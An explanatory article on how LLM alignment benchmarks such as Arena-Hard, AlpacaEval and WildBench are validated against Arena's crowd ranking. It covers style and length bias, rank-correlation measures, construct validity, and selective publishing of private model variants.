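# Validating alignment benchmarks against a biased reference

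## What is an alignment benchmark, and why is it checked against a crowd ranking?

An alignment benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method, meant to rank language models by how well their open-ended answers match what people want. "Alignment" here covers following instructions and giving helpful answers as well as safety. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench are well-known examples. Developers use them to choose between versions of a model without paying people to read thousands of answers.

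Unlike a mathematics test, a request for a travel blog post has no answer key, so nobody can look up whether a benchmark scored the answers correctly. Designers therefore compare the benchmark's ranking of models with one produced by people, nearly always the crowd ranking on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website where volunteers vote between answers from two anonymous models. If the two rankings agree, the designers take the benchmark to be valid. But both the voters and the language models that do the scoring reward length and formatting beyond what these add to an answer (style bias), so the rankings may agree partly because they share this bias. Medical researchers have long faced the same difficulty when judging a new diagnostic test against an older, fallible one.

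### From prompt to score

AlpacaEval has the simplest design. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 805 instructions. The model under evaluation and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores or compares other models' answers, receives both answers in random order and outputs the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. The baseline's win rate against itself is exactly 50%.

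Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of using a language model as a judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They distinguished three ways of judging: comparing two answers, grading one answer alone, and grading with a reference solution. On MT-Bench, their benchmark of 80 two-turn questions, and on early Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. The order of the answers also mattered. When two very similar answers were swapped, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases.

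Arena-Hard deals with this by running every comparison twice, with the positions of the two answers swapped. To choose its prompts, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 user queries from Arena into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each query had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. They discarded queries with fewer than six and drew two from each of 250 topics, for a total of 500 prompts. The judge writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale, so a heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. A statistical model, explained below, converts the 1,000 judgments per model into a win rate against the baseline.

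*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) adds a checklist that the judge works through before scoring. It has 1,024 tasks selected from about a million logged conversations between people and chatbots, and each task has five to ten checklist questions written with the help of two language models. For an essay request, one question is whether the essay runs past the 1,200 words the user wanted. The benchmark produces two scores. WB-Reward compares the model with three baselines of different strength and gives 1 point for a much better answer, half a point for a slightly better one, nothing for a tie, minus half a point for a slightly worse one, and minus 1 point for a much worse one. WB-Score grades each answer alone from 1 to 10.

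Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) built *MixEval* by collecting real queries from the web and matching each with the most similar question in existing tests that have answer keys, so it doesn't require judgments of open-ended answers. They still validated it like the others, by its correlation with Arena.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena is useful because people judge the models on questions they chose themselves, but it is expensive. Ni and colleagues estimate that ranking one model there costs about $2,936, assuming five cents a vote, while Li and colleagues give $20 for a run of Arena-Hard. A benchmark of this kind is a cheaper substitute for the crowd, so the obvious way to check it is to compare its results with the crowd's.

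A visitor to Arena types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one, declares a tie, or marks both as bad, and only then sees which models wrote them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, on more than 50 models. They expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, and acknowledged that the votes concern helpfulness and not safety. To check the votes, they had graduate students relabel a sample of comparisons blind, taking three to five minutes on each to verify facts. The crowd agreed with individual students in 73% to 83% of cases. Two students agreed in 79% of cases for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between these rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

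To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength score. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 75 prefer A, while another 100 compare B with C and 60 prefer B. Nobody has compared A with C. Only differences in strength matter, so we can set C's strength to 0. B's odds of beating C are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so B's strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.405. A's odds of beating B are 75 to 25, or 3, whose logarithm is 1.099, so A's strength is 0.405 + 1.099 = 1.504. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 1 / (1 + e^(−1.504)), or about 82%, of votes.

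With dozens of models and inconsistent voters, no set of strengths matches the results for every pair exactly, so the software looks for the set that makes the recorded votes most likely. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the leaderboard still uses this statistical model. Each model's strength is a single number that reflects whatever sways voters, whether a correct proof or a neat bulleted list.

Each score also has a confidence interval, since another sample of votes would have given a slightly different result. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, OpenAI's o3 scores 1079 (interval 1073 to 1086) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 1061 (interval 1055 to 1067). The intervals do not overlap, so o3 can be ranked higher with confidence, but the gap is small. On the chess-style scale that Arena publishes, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote,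 so an 18-point lead means winning about 53% of votes.

### The vocabulary of diagnostic testing

Medical researchers have names for the parts of such a comparison, and the names carry over to benchmarks with little change.

| Term | In medicine | In benchmark validation |
|---|---|---|
| Target (target condition) | The disease the test should detect | The property the benchmark should measure, such as correctness, honesty or user satisfaction |
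| Index test | The new test under evaluation | The benchmark under validation |
| Reference standard | The measurement against which researchers check the new test | Usually the crowd ranking |
| Gold standard | A reference standard assumed to make no errors | A ranking assumed to match the target exactly |
| Sensitivity | Share of ill people whom the test flags | For example, share of correct answers that a judge accepts |
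| Specificity | Share of healthy people whom the test clears | For example, share of wrong answers that a judge rejects |
| Conditional independence | Once a patient's true state is known, one test's errors say nothing about the other's | Once it is known which answer is better, the judge's errors say nothing about the voters' |

Sensitivity and specificity require a yes-or-no truth, so they apply more easily to single answers than to whole rankings. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 ran 20 trials judging answers to ten mathematics questions and accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, a specificity of 30% on that small set. When it had a reference solution, it failed only 3 times, and the specificity rose to 85%.

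Conditional independence matters most for what follows. Suppose two medical tests each miss 10% of ill patients. If their errors are independent, both tests miss the same patient in 1% of cases, so at least one test detects the illness in the other 99%. But if both react to the same substance in the blood, and some patients lack it, the tests can miss the same 10%. They would then agree on every ill patient and still be wrong about one in ten. Similarly, a judge and a crowd that both tend to prefer the longer of two answers can agree on which is better and both be wrong.

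Researchers disagree about which of these terms fits Arena. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard for assessing human preferences, which is almost true by definition if the target is preference itself. Ni and colleagues called Arena "one of the gold standards within the community". Dubois and colleagues called it a "silver standard" because internet users may attend more to surface features than to qualities that are harder to judge, like factual accuracy.

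### Measures of agreement

Two of the usual measures look only at the order of the models. Spearman's correlation takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks and, for *n* models without ties, computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Like Spearman's correlation, it runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. If the crowd ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a benchmark ranks them B, A, C, E, D, four models are off by one place, and Spearman's value is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are reversed, so Kendall's value is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because the same disagreement gives different values, a reader who mistakes one measure for the other will misjudge its size. Some papers also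 report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves, rather than their ranks, fall on a straight line.

None of these measures accounts for how certain the ranks are, so Li and colleagues proposed two more. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals on the benchmark do not overlap. Agreement is the average score across model pairs, where a pair scores 1 if the benchmark and the crowd both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if the benchmark cannot separate them.

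The published agreement figures only make sense if the average covers just the pairs that the crowd ranking separates with confidence, which is how Arena defined it in the post that launched the benchmark. Agreement therefore leaves out the closest contests, where the crowd has not settled on an order. Li and colleagues write that the average runs over all pairs, with 0 also for those that the crowd ranking cannot separate. Under that rule, agreement could not exceed Arena's own separability, which is 85.8% in their data, but they report 90.9% for Arena-Hard.

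MT-Bench motivated the new measures. Its Spearman correlation with Arena was high, at 0.899 on 20 models, but its separability was only 22.6% and its agreement 26.6%. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as Arena but left most neighboring models statistically indistinguishable.

### The figures at launch

In April 2024, Arena launched Arena-Hard with 89.1% agreement on 20 models. This number is an agreement score as defined above, though it often appears next to correlations. Li and colleagues later reported 90.9% for the same measure, along with a Spearman correlation of 0.932 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a Kendall correlation of 0.80 means that the benchmark and the crowd ordered about 19 pairs differently.

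Dubois and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for AlpacaEval on 38 models, and 0.98 for a version that corrects for answer length. Ni and colleagues reported ranking correlations of 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for its harder subset, MixEval-Hard.

WildBench's headline result is a Pearson correlation of 0.98 between WB-Reward and Arena's ratings on hard English prompts, calculated on the six highest-ranked models in the comparison. On all 14 models for which Lin and colleagues had data, the Pearson correlation was 0.973, Spearman's 0.978 and Kendall's 0.912, so the result does not depend on the choice of six. A bigger concern is that the crowd ranking influenced the benchmark's design. Lin and colleagues tried several settings for a rule that turns a narrow win into a tie when the winning answer is much longer, and kept the one that correlated best with Arena. They also cited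 correlation with Arena to defend the checklists. Agreement with a reference is weaker evidence when the benchmark was tuned to achieve it than when the design was fixed beforehand.

### Rechecking the figures on other models

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, November 2025) compared many of these benchmarks on a common set of 23 models. Its main purpose was to introduce a new benchmark, AlignEval, which measures how well a model judges the answers of others and never scores the model's own answers.

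Liu and colleagues based AlignEval on their finding that models whose answers GPT-4o ranks highly also tend to agree with GPT-4o when judging answers. They had GPT-4o rank 15 models by the quality of their answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, then ranked the same models by how often their verdicts on pairs of answers matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.971 after they discarded the roughly 50% of comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, and 0.793 without that filter. They turned the remaining comparisons into 2,671 test items, each with a prompt, two answers and a stored verdict. One version of AlignEval uses GPT-4o's verdicts and another uses those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A new model only has to pick the better answer in each item, so nobody has to pay to run the judge again.

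The comparison uses Arena's style-controlled ranking of April 18, 2025, which adjusts for length and formatting. An appendix repeats the comparison with the plain ranking. The table shows both results alongside the launch figures.

| Benchmark | At launch | 23 models, style-controlled ranking | 23 models, plain ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.94 | 0.761 | 0.839 |
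| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.96 | 0.816 | 0.727 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o verdicts | – | 0.856 | 0.847 |
| AlignEval, Claude verdicts | – | 0.885 | 0.848 |
| IFEval | – | 0.919 | 0.893 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all the benchmarks correlate less well with Arena than their designers reported at release, and suggest that the stronger models in their sample are harder to rank. The drop is large for AlpacaEval and MixEval whichever ranking serves as the reference, but the conclusion does not hold for Arena-Hard. The launch figures in the table come from plain rankings, and Arena-Hard's correlation with the plain ranking is 0.936, slightly above its 2024 value. It falls to 0.905 only when the reference changes.

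IFEval uses simple rules to check whether a model follows precise instructions, many of them about format. It uses no judge and isn't designed to imitate human preference. Surprisingly, it correlated better with the style-controlled ranking than Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MixEval did. Averaging a model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval raised the correlation to 0.946. A test can evidently match the crowd ranking closely while measuring something much narrower than how well a model serves users.

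Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Arena is "not a true 'gold standard'" because its data collection is opaque and may be biased. They use it for lack of a better alternative and to stay consistent with common practice.

An earlier paper, *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), shows how far such correlations can shift when only the set of models changes. It proposed a system in which language models debate each other and a committee of other models picks the winner. The paper compared the system's ranking with Arena's on nine models, then added six newer ones and recalculated the correlations for both the system and existing benchmarks.

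| Benchmark | Spearman, 9 models | Spearman, 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Arena | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.857 | 0.454 |
| MT-Bench | 0.829 | 0.887 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.821 | 0.763 |

Although neither benchmark's method had changed, Arena-Hard fell from the best of the existing benchmarks to one of the worst, and MT-Bench, which Li and colleagues had found so poor at separating models, took first place.

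The Spearman values in the first column are less reliable than they look. Nine models without ties cannot produce 0.857, 0.829 or 0.821, because the sum of squared rank differences would not be a whole number. Seven models can produce 0.857 and 0.821, and six can produce 0.829. Zhao and colleagues probably had scores for only some of the nine models on each of the older benchmarks, and so compared correlations from different sets of models. With seven models, swapping two neighbors in a perfect ranking lowers the Spearman value by 0.036, which is the whole difference between Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval in that column.

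## What is the crowd ranking supposed to measure?

All of these correlations use the crowd ranking as the reference. Whether a benchmark should match that ranking depends on what we want to measure, and so does whether the crowd is biased. For example, a voter might pick the longer of two answers just because it is longer. That vote is correct if we want to measure what voters prefer, but it may be an error if we want to measure factual accuracy.

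Medical researchers have to name their target condition before they choose a reference standard. This is easy for Down syndrome, because the condition is an extra copy of chromosome 21 and a chromosome test is the obvious reference for ultrasound screening. Bowel polyps are harder, because researchers must decide whether a scan should find every polyp or only those large enough to need further investigation. Suppose a scan flags a 4-millimeter polyp and a colonoscopy confirms it. The scan was right if every polyp counts, but it raised a false alarm if only polyps above 6 millimeters count. The scan's specificity therefore depends on which polyps the researchers decide to count.

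### Three candidate targets

One possible target is what Arena's voters prefer. A taste for long, formatted answers is then part of what the ranking should measure, and removing it would make the ranking less accurate. Too few votes or a poor statistical summary could still make the ranking wrong. But this target is narrow, because Arena's voters are self-selected and choose their own prompts. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a skeptical paper about AI, concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries, and not performance in long tasks with real consequences. The evidence it cites concerns private testing and unequal access to Arena's data, which does not support the claim about persuasiveness, but its point about the range of tasks is fair.

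A more demanding target is what users would endorse on reflection, after checking the facts or running the code. By that standard, preferring an answer for its style is sometimes a mistake. Someone comparing five phones may still be glad of a table an hour later, but someone who wanted a date may not still be glad of four paragraphs. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates what sways Arena voters, and its model counts a link the same whether or not it works. A voter who liked an answer for its sources would presumably change the vote on finding that the links were broken.

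Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck Arena votes. The students verified facts before choosing, so their votes come closest to measuring reflective preference. But they were judging answers to other people's questions, so they could find factual errors more easily than they could tell what the person asking would have wanted.

The remaining candidate is a set of qualities that don't depend on what anyone likes, such as correctness, honesty and safety. Neat formatting doesn't correct a wrong dose, so a rater's preference for formatting is an error whenever it changes the verdict. Longer answers may still be better on average because they have room for a step that a short answer omits, but then raters should credit the step rather than the length. These qualities can also conflict, so this target may not produce a single ranking. For example, a model that refuses more requests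 may be safer but less helpful.

### Is style part of quality?

There is a good argument for counting style. People ask questions to use the answers, and a correct proof in one unbroken paragraph is little use to a student who cannot follow it. Teachers and editors treat clear presentation as part of doing the job well. If two answers have the same content, the one that is easier to read is better, and a ranking that removed style entirely would leave out something users need.

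Fradkin and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They fitted their model to about 115,000 English-language votes, using a language model to score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Among equally accurate answers, the average voter preferred longer ones and ones with tables. They then turned the tastes of 100 simulated users into short instructions, such as a request for concise answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 prompts with and without them. The model predicted that the intended user would prefer the tailored answer 68% of the time, but the average user only 49%. Links, emoji, tables and length accounted for nearly all the predicted gain. No person voted on the tailored answers, and 42% of the predicted gain came from links that may not have worked.

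Layout can help readers, but a vote for it doesn't always mean that it helped. Votes are recorded without reasons, so someone who chose a table because it made a comparison easy casts the same vote as someone who chose it because it looked thorough. Voters can also see length and formatting at a glance, while finding a false claim takes work, so there is reason to expect them to give style too much weight.

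The argument also supports fitting style to the reader more than rewarding style in general. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table and 46% dislike emoji, although both features help an answer win on average. Treating all style as error is therefore a mistake, but the votes alone cannot show how much of it is quality.

### Validating a test without an adequate criterion

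Psychologists faced this problem with intelligence and personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished several kinds of validity, two of which matter here. Criterion validity is how well a test agrees with another measure, the criterion, that the tester accepts as what matters. An employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test if its scores predict good work. Researchers also check criterion validity when they propose replacing one test with another, such as dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test. Comparing a benchmark with Arena follows the same procedure, and it is sound if the target is the voters' preference, because the votes are then the criterion by definition.

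Construct validity concerns a quality that no available measure fully captures, such as anxiety or, for language models, honesty. Cronbach and Meehl argued that researchers studying such a quality should stop looking for a single criterion. Instead, they should predict what the quality correlates with, what it is unrelated to and what changes it, and then test those predictions. In one of their illustrations, a test of proneness to anxiety correlates 0.50 with sweating after news of a failed exam, 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The correlation with sweating alone might mean that the test measures academic ambition, but this is unlikely because the test is unrelated to social class and career aims.

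Another of their examples resembles benchmark validation. A psychologist wants to know whether counting dots in a patient's drawing reveals "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so a correlation shows only that the test and the ratings have something in common. The same is true of a benchmark that correlates with Arena, where the common factor could be correctness, style or both.

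A flawed criterion can still be a useful starting point. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. It then replaced touch because different observers got the same reading, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists could explain why heat expands mercury. A benchmark might replace the crowd ranking as the standard in the same way, but it would need similar evidence, which a higher correlation with the crowd cannot provide.

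Cronbach and Meehl also describe a check, proposed by the psychologist Gulliksen, that suits the dispute about style. Coaching often raises pupils' test scores. The score is still a good measure of ability if their schoolwork improves too, but a poor one if only the score goes up. Similarly, a developer could train a model to write longer answers with more headings, then check whether anything besides its rating improves.

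A correlation can sometimes put a limit on a test's validity. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, the share that reflects creativity is tentatively at least 36%, and so between 36% and 84%. The same calculation would work for style, but only once it is settled that style is not part of what the ranking should measure, which is the point in dispute.

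None of these methods helps when people mean different things by the same word. Cronbach and Meehl note that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks and another includes suppressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. "Quality" is just as ambiguous when one reader includes a clear layout and another means only correctness.

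### Whose preferences does the ranking pool?

Even if the crowd ranking is meant to measure voters' preferences, those preferences differ. The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model the same strength for all voters. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that this treats real differences in taste as noise around a shared ranking.

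*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations to show what this can hide. Each person ranks six models, *a* to *f*, from best to worst.

| Population | Rankings |
|---|---|
| First | 60% of people: *abcdef*; 40%: *fedcba* |
| Second | 10% of people each: *abcfde*, *cbdfea*, *cdafbe*, *aebfdc*, *bedfac*, *adefcb*, *adefbc*, *bcefad*, *bcefda*, *acdfeb* |

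In both populations, 60% of people prefer the model with the earlier letter in each of the 15 pairs. The pairwise votes therefore look the same, and the Bradley–Terry model ranks the models from *a* to *f* both times. If everyone tries the top three, 40% of people in the first population try only the three models they like least. In the second, everyone tries their favorite, which is *a* for 50% of people, *b* for 30% and *c* for 20%.

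Haghtalab and colleagues test for this failure with a condition called local stability. A list of the top *k* models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything on the list. With three models the limit is a third. In the first population, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of *a*, *b* and *c*, so the list of those three is not locally stable.

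The paper simulated users from Arena data to test whether real leaderboards break the condition. It clustered users around the model ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five models when users within a cluster agreed closely, only for the top five when they varied more, and never when they varied widely. These failures were mild and occurred in a simulated population. The paper's own ranking method never failed, but it requires control over which models each user compares next, so it does not work on votes that Arena has already collected.

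Studies of actual votes report larger differences, though some of their figures are weaker evidence than they appear. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The users' rankings had an average Spearman correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but only 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences.

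Sparse data are a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Users averaged 59 prompts each, but 20 models form 190 pairs. A Bradley–Terry fit can give an extreme score to a model that won its only contest, whereas one vote moves an Elo rating by at most 32 points. Even users with identical tastes would get different rankings from so few votes. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

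*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 89,000 votes in 116 languages and found that 72% of decisive votes were canceled by opposite votes on the same two models. If two models are close in quality, votes will split even among people who want the same thing, so this isn't good evidence of different tastes. A 64-to-36 split is enough to cancel 72 votes in every 100.

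The comparison by language is more convincing. Rankings based on one language or language family separated the models much more clearly than rankings based on random groups of votes. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this difference probably reflects how well each model writes the language rather than voters' tastes, but a single ranking hides both.

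Fradkin and colleagues estimate that for 53% of users, the best of ten models is not the one best for the average user. But they treated every vote as coming from a different person, so they cannot distinguish lasting differences between users from changes in what one user wants. Someone who wants a short answer today and a long one tomorrow looks the same in their data as two people who disagree. Repeated comparisons by the same people on the same kinds of task would separate these cases.

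### Do preferences track knowledge, instruction following and safety?

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (September 2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether LLM judges' preferences are a good guide to more concrete qualities. They first compared the results of eight leading models on Arena, Arena-Hard and two collections of conventional tests, HELM and LiveBench. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

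| | HELM | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.40 | 0.51 |

HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other, and Arena-Hard and Arena at 0.81. The claim in the paper's abstract that judge preferences "do not correlate" with measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following is stronger than these figures support. The correlations are all positive, and with only eight models even a correlation of 0.68 could be due to chance. The crowd's ranking was also closer to the conventional tests than the ranking from the judge meant to stand in for it.

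Feuer and colleagues then asked judges to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across four judges, the style rating correlated with the overall score at an average of 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The high correlation for style is not a measure of style bias. The instructions defined good style as varied, friendly writing without unnecessary lists, which is nearly the opposite of heavy formatting. The same judge also gave both ratings, so a good overall impression may have raised the style rating instead of the other way round.

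Altering the answers was a better experiment. When the researchers changed one important fact in each answer of the top-scoring model, its Arena-Hard score fell by only 13%. Having another model compress the answers without removing any factual claims lowered the score by 63%, and giving them a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. If the target is correctness, this judge gave far too little weight to factual errors compared with length and tone.

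They also ran something close to Gulliksen's coaching test. They trained small models on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization, and checked them on SOS-Bench, a collection of existing tests with known answers. One model's Arena-Hard score rose from 4.3 to 12.4, while its knowledge score fell from 25.5 to 24.5 and its scores for instruction following and safety rose by less than a point. Another model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while it lost 1.8 points on knowledge and gained 5 on safety. So the coaching had some real benefits, but they were far smaller than one would expect from the judge's scores.

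These experiments all concern LLM judges, and later work on the crowd is more favorable. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the ranking from IFEval, one of the instruction-following tests in SOS-Bench, closely matched Arena's, so the crowd ranking tracks instruction following. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more to Arena voters than any other feature of an answer. All else equal, an average voter would choose an answer scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy over one scored 3 about 73% of the time.

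Smaller errors affect votes much less. The same voter would choose a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time, and an answer can gain a bigger advantage by being much longer. The true effect of accuracy may be somewhat larger, because the scores contain errors. When a second language model rescored a sample, it agreed with the original scores on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high in 81% of cases. Neither study tested whether the votes reflect safety.

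## How biased are the crowd's votes, and do they still put models in the right order?

Votes can put models in the wrong order through random error or systematic error. Random error arises because Arena has only a sample of votes. Systematic error pushes the scores the same way in every sample, for example because most voters like bold text. More votes reduce random error but not systematic error.

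If a model wins about half of its *n* votes, the standard error of its win rate is 50/√*n* percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is roughly 350/√*n* points. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 22 points either side of the score after 1,000 votes and about 5 points after 16,000. If voters' taste for bold text adds 18 points to the score, and bold text is not part of the target, the interval will include the correct score more often than not after 1,000 votes but almost never after 16,000.

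Since November 2025, Arena has published a rank spread for each model alongside its confidence interval. The spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. For example, a model whose interval lies entirely below those of two models and overlaps those of three others could rank anywhere from third to sixth. Both the interval and the spread cover only random error.

### Style, position and speed

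The French government runs Compar:IA, an arena that works much like Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 127,000 of its votes on 116 models in *What Wins a Vote?*. They added measures of formatting, length and language to the Bradley–Terry model, so their estimates account for each model's overall strength. The table shows an answer's advantage when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The last two columns convert the paper's odds into win rates and points on Arena's scale.

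| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Win rate in an otherwise even contest | Points on Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% | 27 |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% | 18 |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% | 14 |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% | 11 |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% | 6 |

These effects hardly matter in a single vote, but they add up because a model that uses a lot of bold text does so in most of its answers. A model whose answers always had one standard deviation more bold text than its rivals' would gain 18 points, as much as o3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash in Arena's sample output. LMSYS (2024), which ran Arena at the time, introduced the style-controlled ranking for this reason. Adjusting for everything that Zilinskas and colleagues measured moves 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more.

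Not all of this is bias, since varied vocabulary, for example, may reflect better writing. The estimates also depend on which other features the statistical model includes. Bold text goes with 27% higher odds on its own, 19% once the other formatting is included, and 11% after length and language are added too. The link with bold text was much weaker among people who had exchanged several messages with the models before voting, but they may differ from people who stop sooner.

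An answer's position matters less. On Compar:IA, the answer labeled A won 49.94% of decisive votes. In *SocialArena* (2026), a role-playing benchmark, annotators chose option B 43.63% of the time and option A 39.23%. A preference for one position mostly adds noise if every model appears equally often in both.

The longer answer won only 51.05% of SocialArena's comparisons. Its annotators had to apply detailed criteria and justify every choice, which may have kept length from swaying them. But the median difference in length between winner and loser was three tokens (words or parts of words), so they rarely had a noticeably longer answer to prefer. The result is weak evidence that stricter instructions remove length bias.

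*compar:IA* (2026), a paper describing the French arena, lists several other likely biases without measuring them. Voters may prefer a model that responds faster, give too much weight to the opening lines, or vote without reading both answers. A preference for speed would damage the ranking most, because it would help the same models in every comparison. Arbitrary votes do less harm to the order, since they pull all the scores closer together. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns since September 2025. In July 2026, Arena also launched a leaderboard that considers factual accuracy as well as votes.

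### Publishing the best of many variants

Even if every vote were sound, a leaderboard could mislead because developers can choose which scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers could test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names, see the scores, and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants in the months leading up to Llama 4's release. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, while academic laboratories tested none.

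The highest score among several variants tends to overstate the model's true strength, even when the variants are identical. Each score is the true strength plus random error, and the highest score usually has a positive error. With 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 11 points. On average, the highest of ten identical variants' scores is about 17 points too high, and the highest of 27 is about 22 points too high.

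Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The table compares the main claims with that reply and with the rules in Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

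| Issue | Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply | Arena's current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing | A few large companies could test many variants and keep the losing scores secret | Any developer may do this if there is capacity, under a policy public since March 2024 | Developers still receive the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Inflated scores | Testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in a simulation | The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades | Scores are "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release |
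| Identical models | One model received two different scores | The confidence intervals overlap | The leaderboard shows rank spreads |
| Access to data | Open-weight models received 29.7% of the data and fully open-source models 8.9% | Open models account for 40.9% | Public models usually have equal chances of selection |
| Training on Arena data | It raised a model's win rate by 112% | The test was Arena-Hard, not Arena | Arena still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models |
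| Retired models | Arena quietly retired 205 models but officially listed only 47 | Arena will mark retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena. Arena began as a university research project but now sells evaluations to AI developers. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

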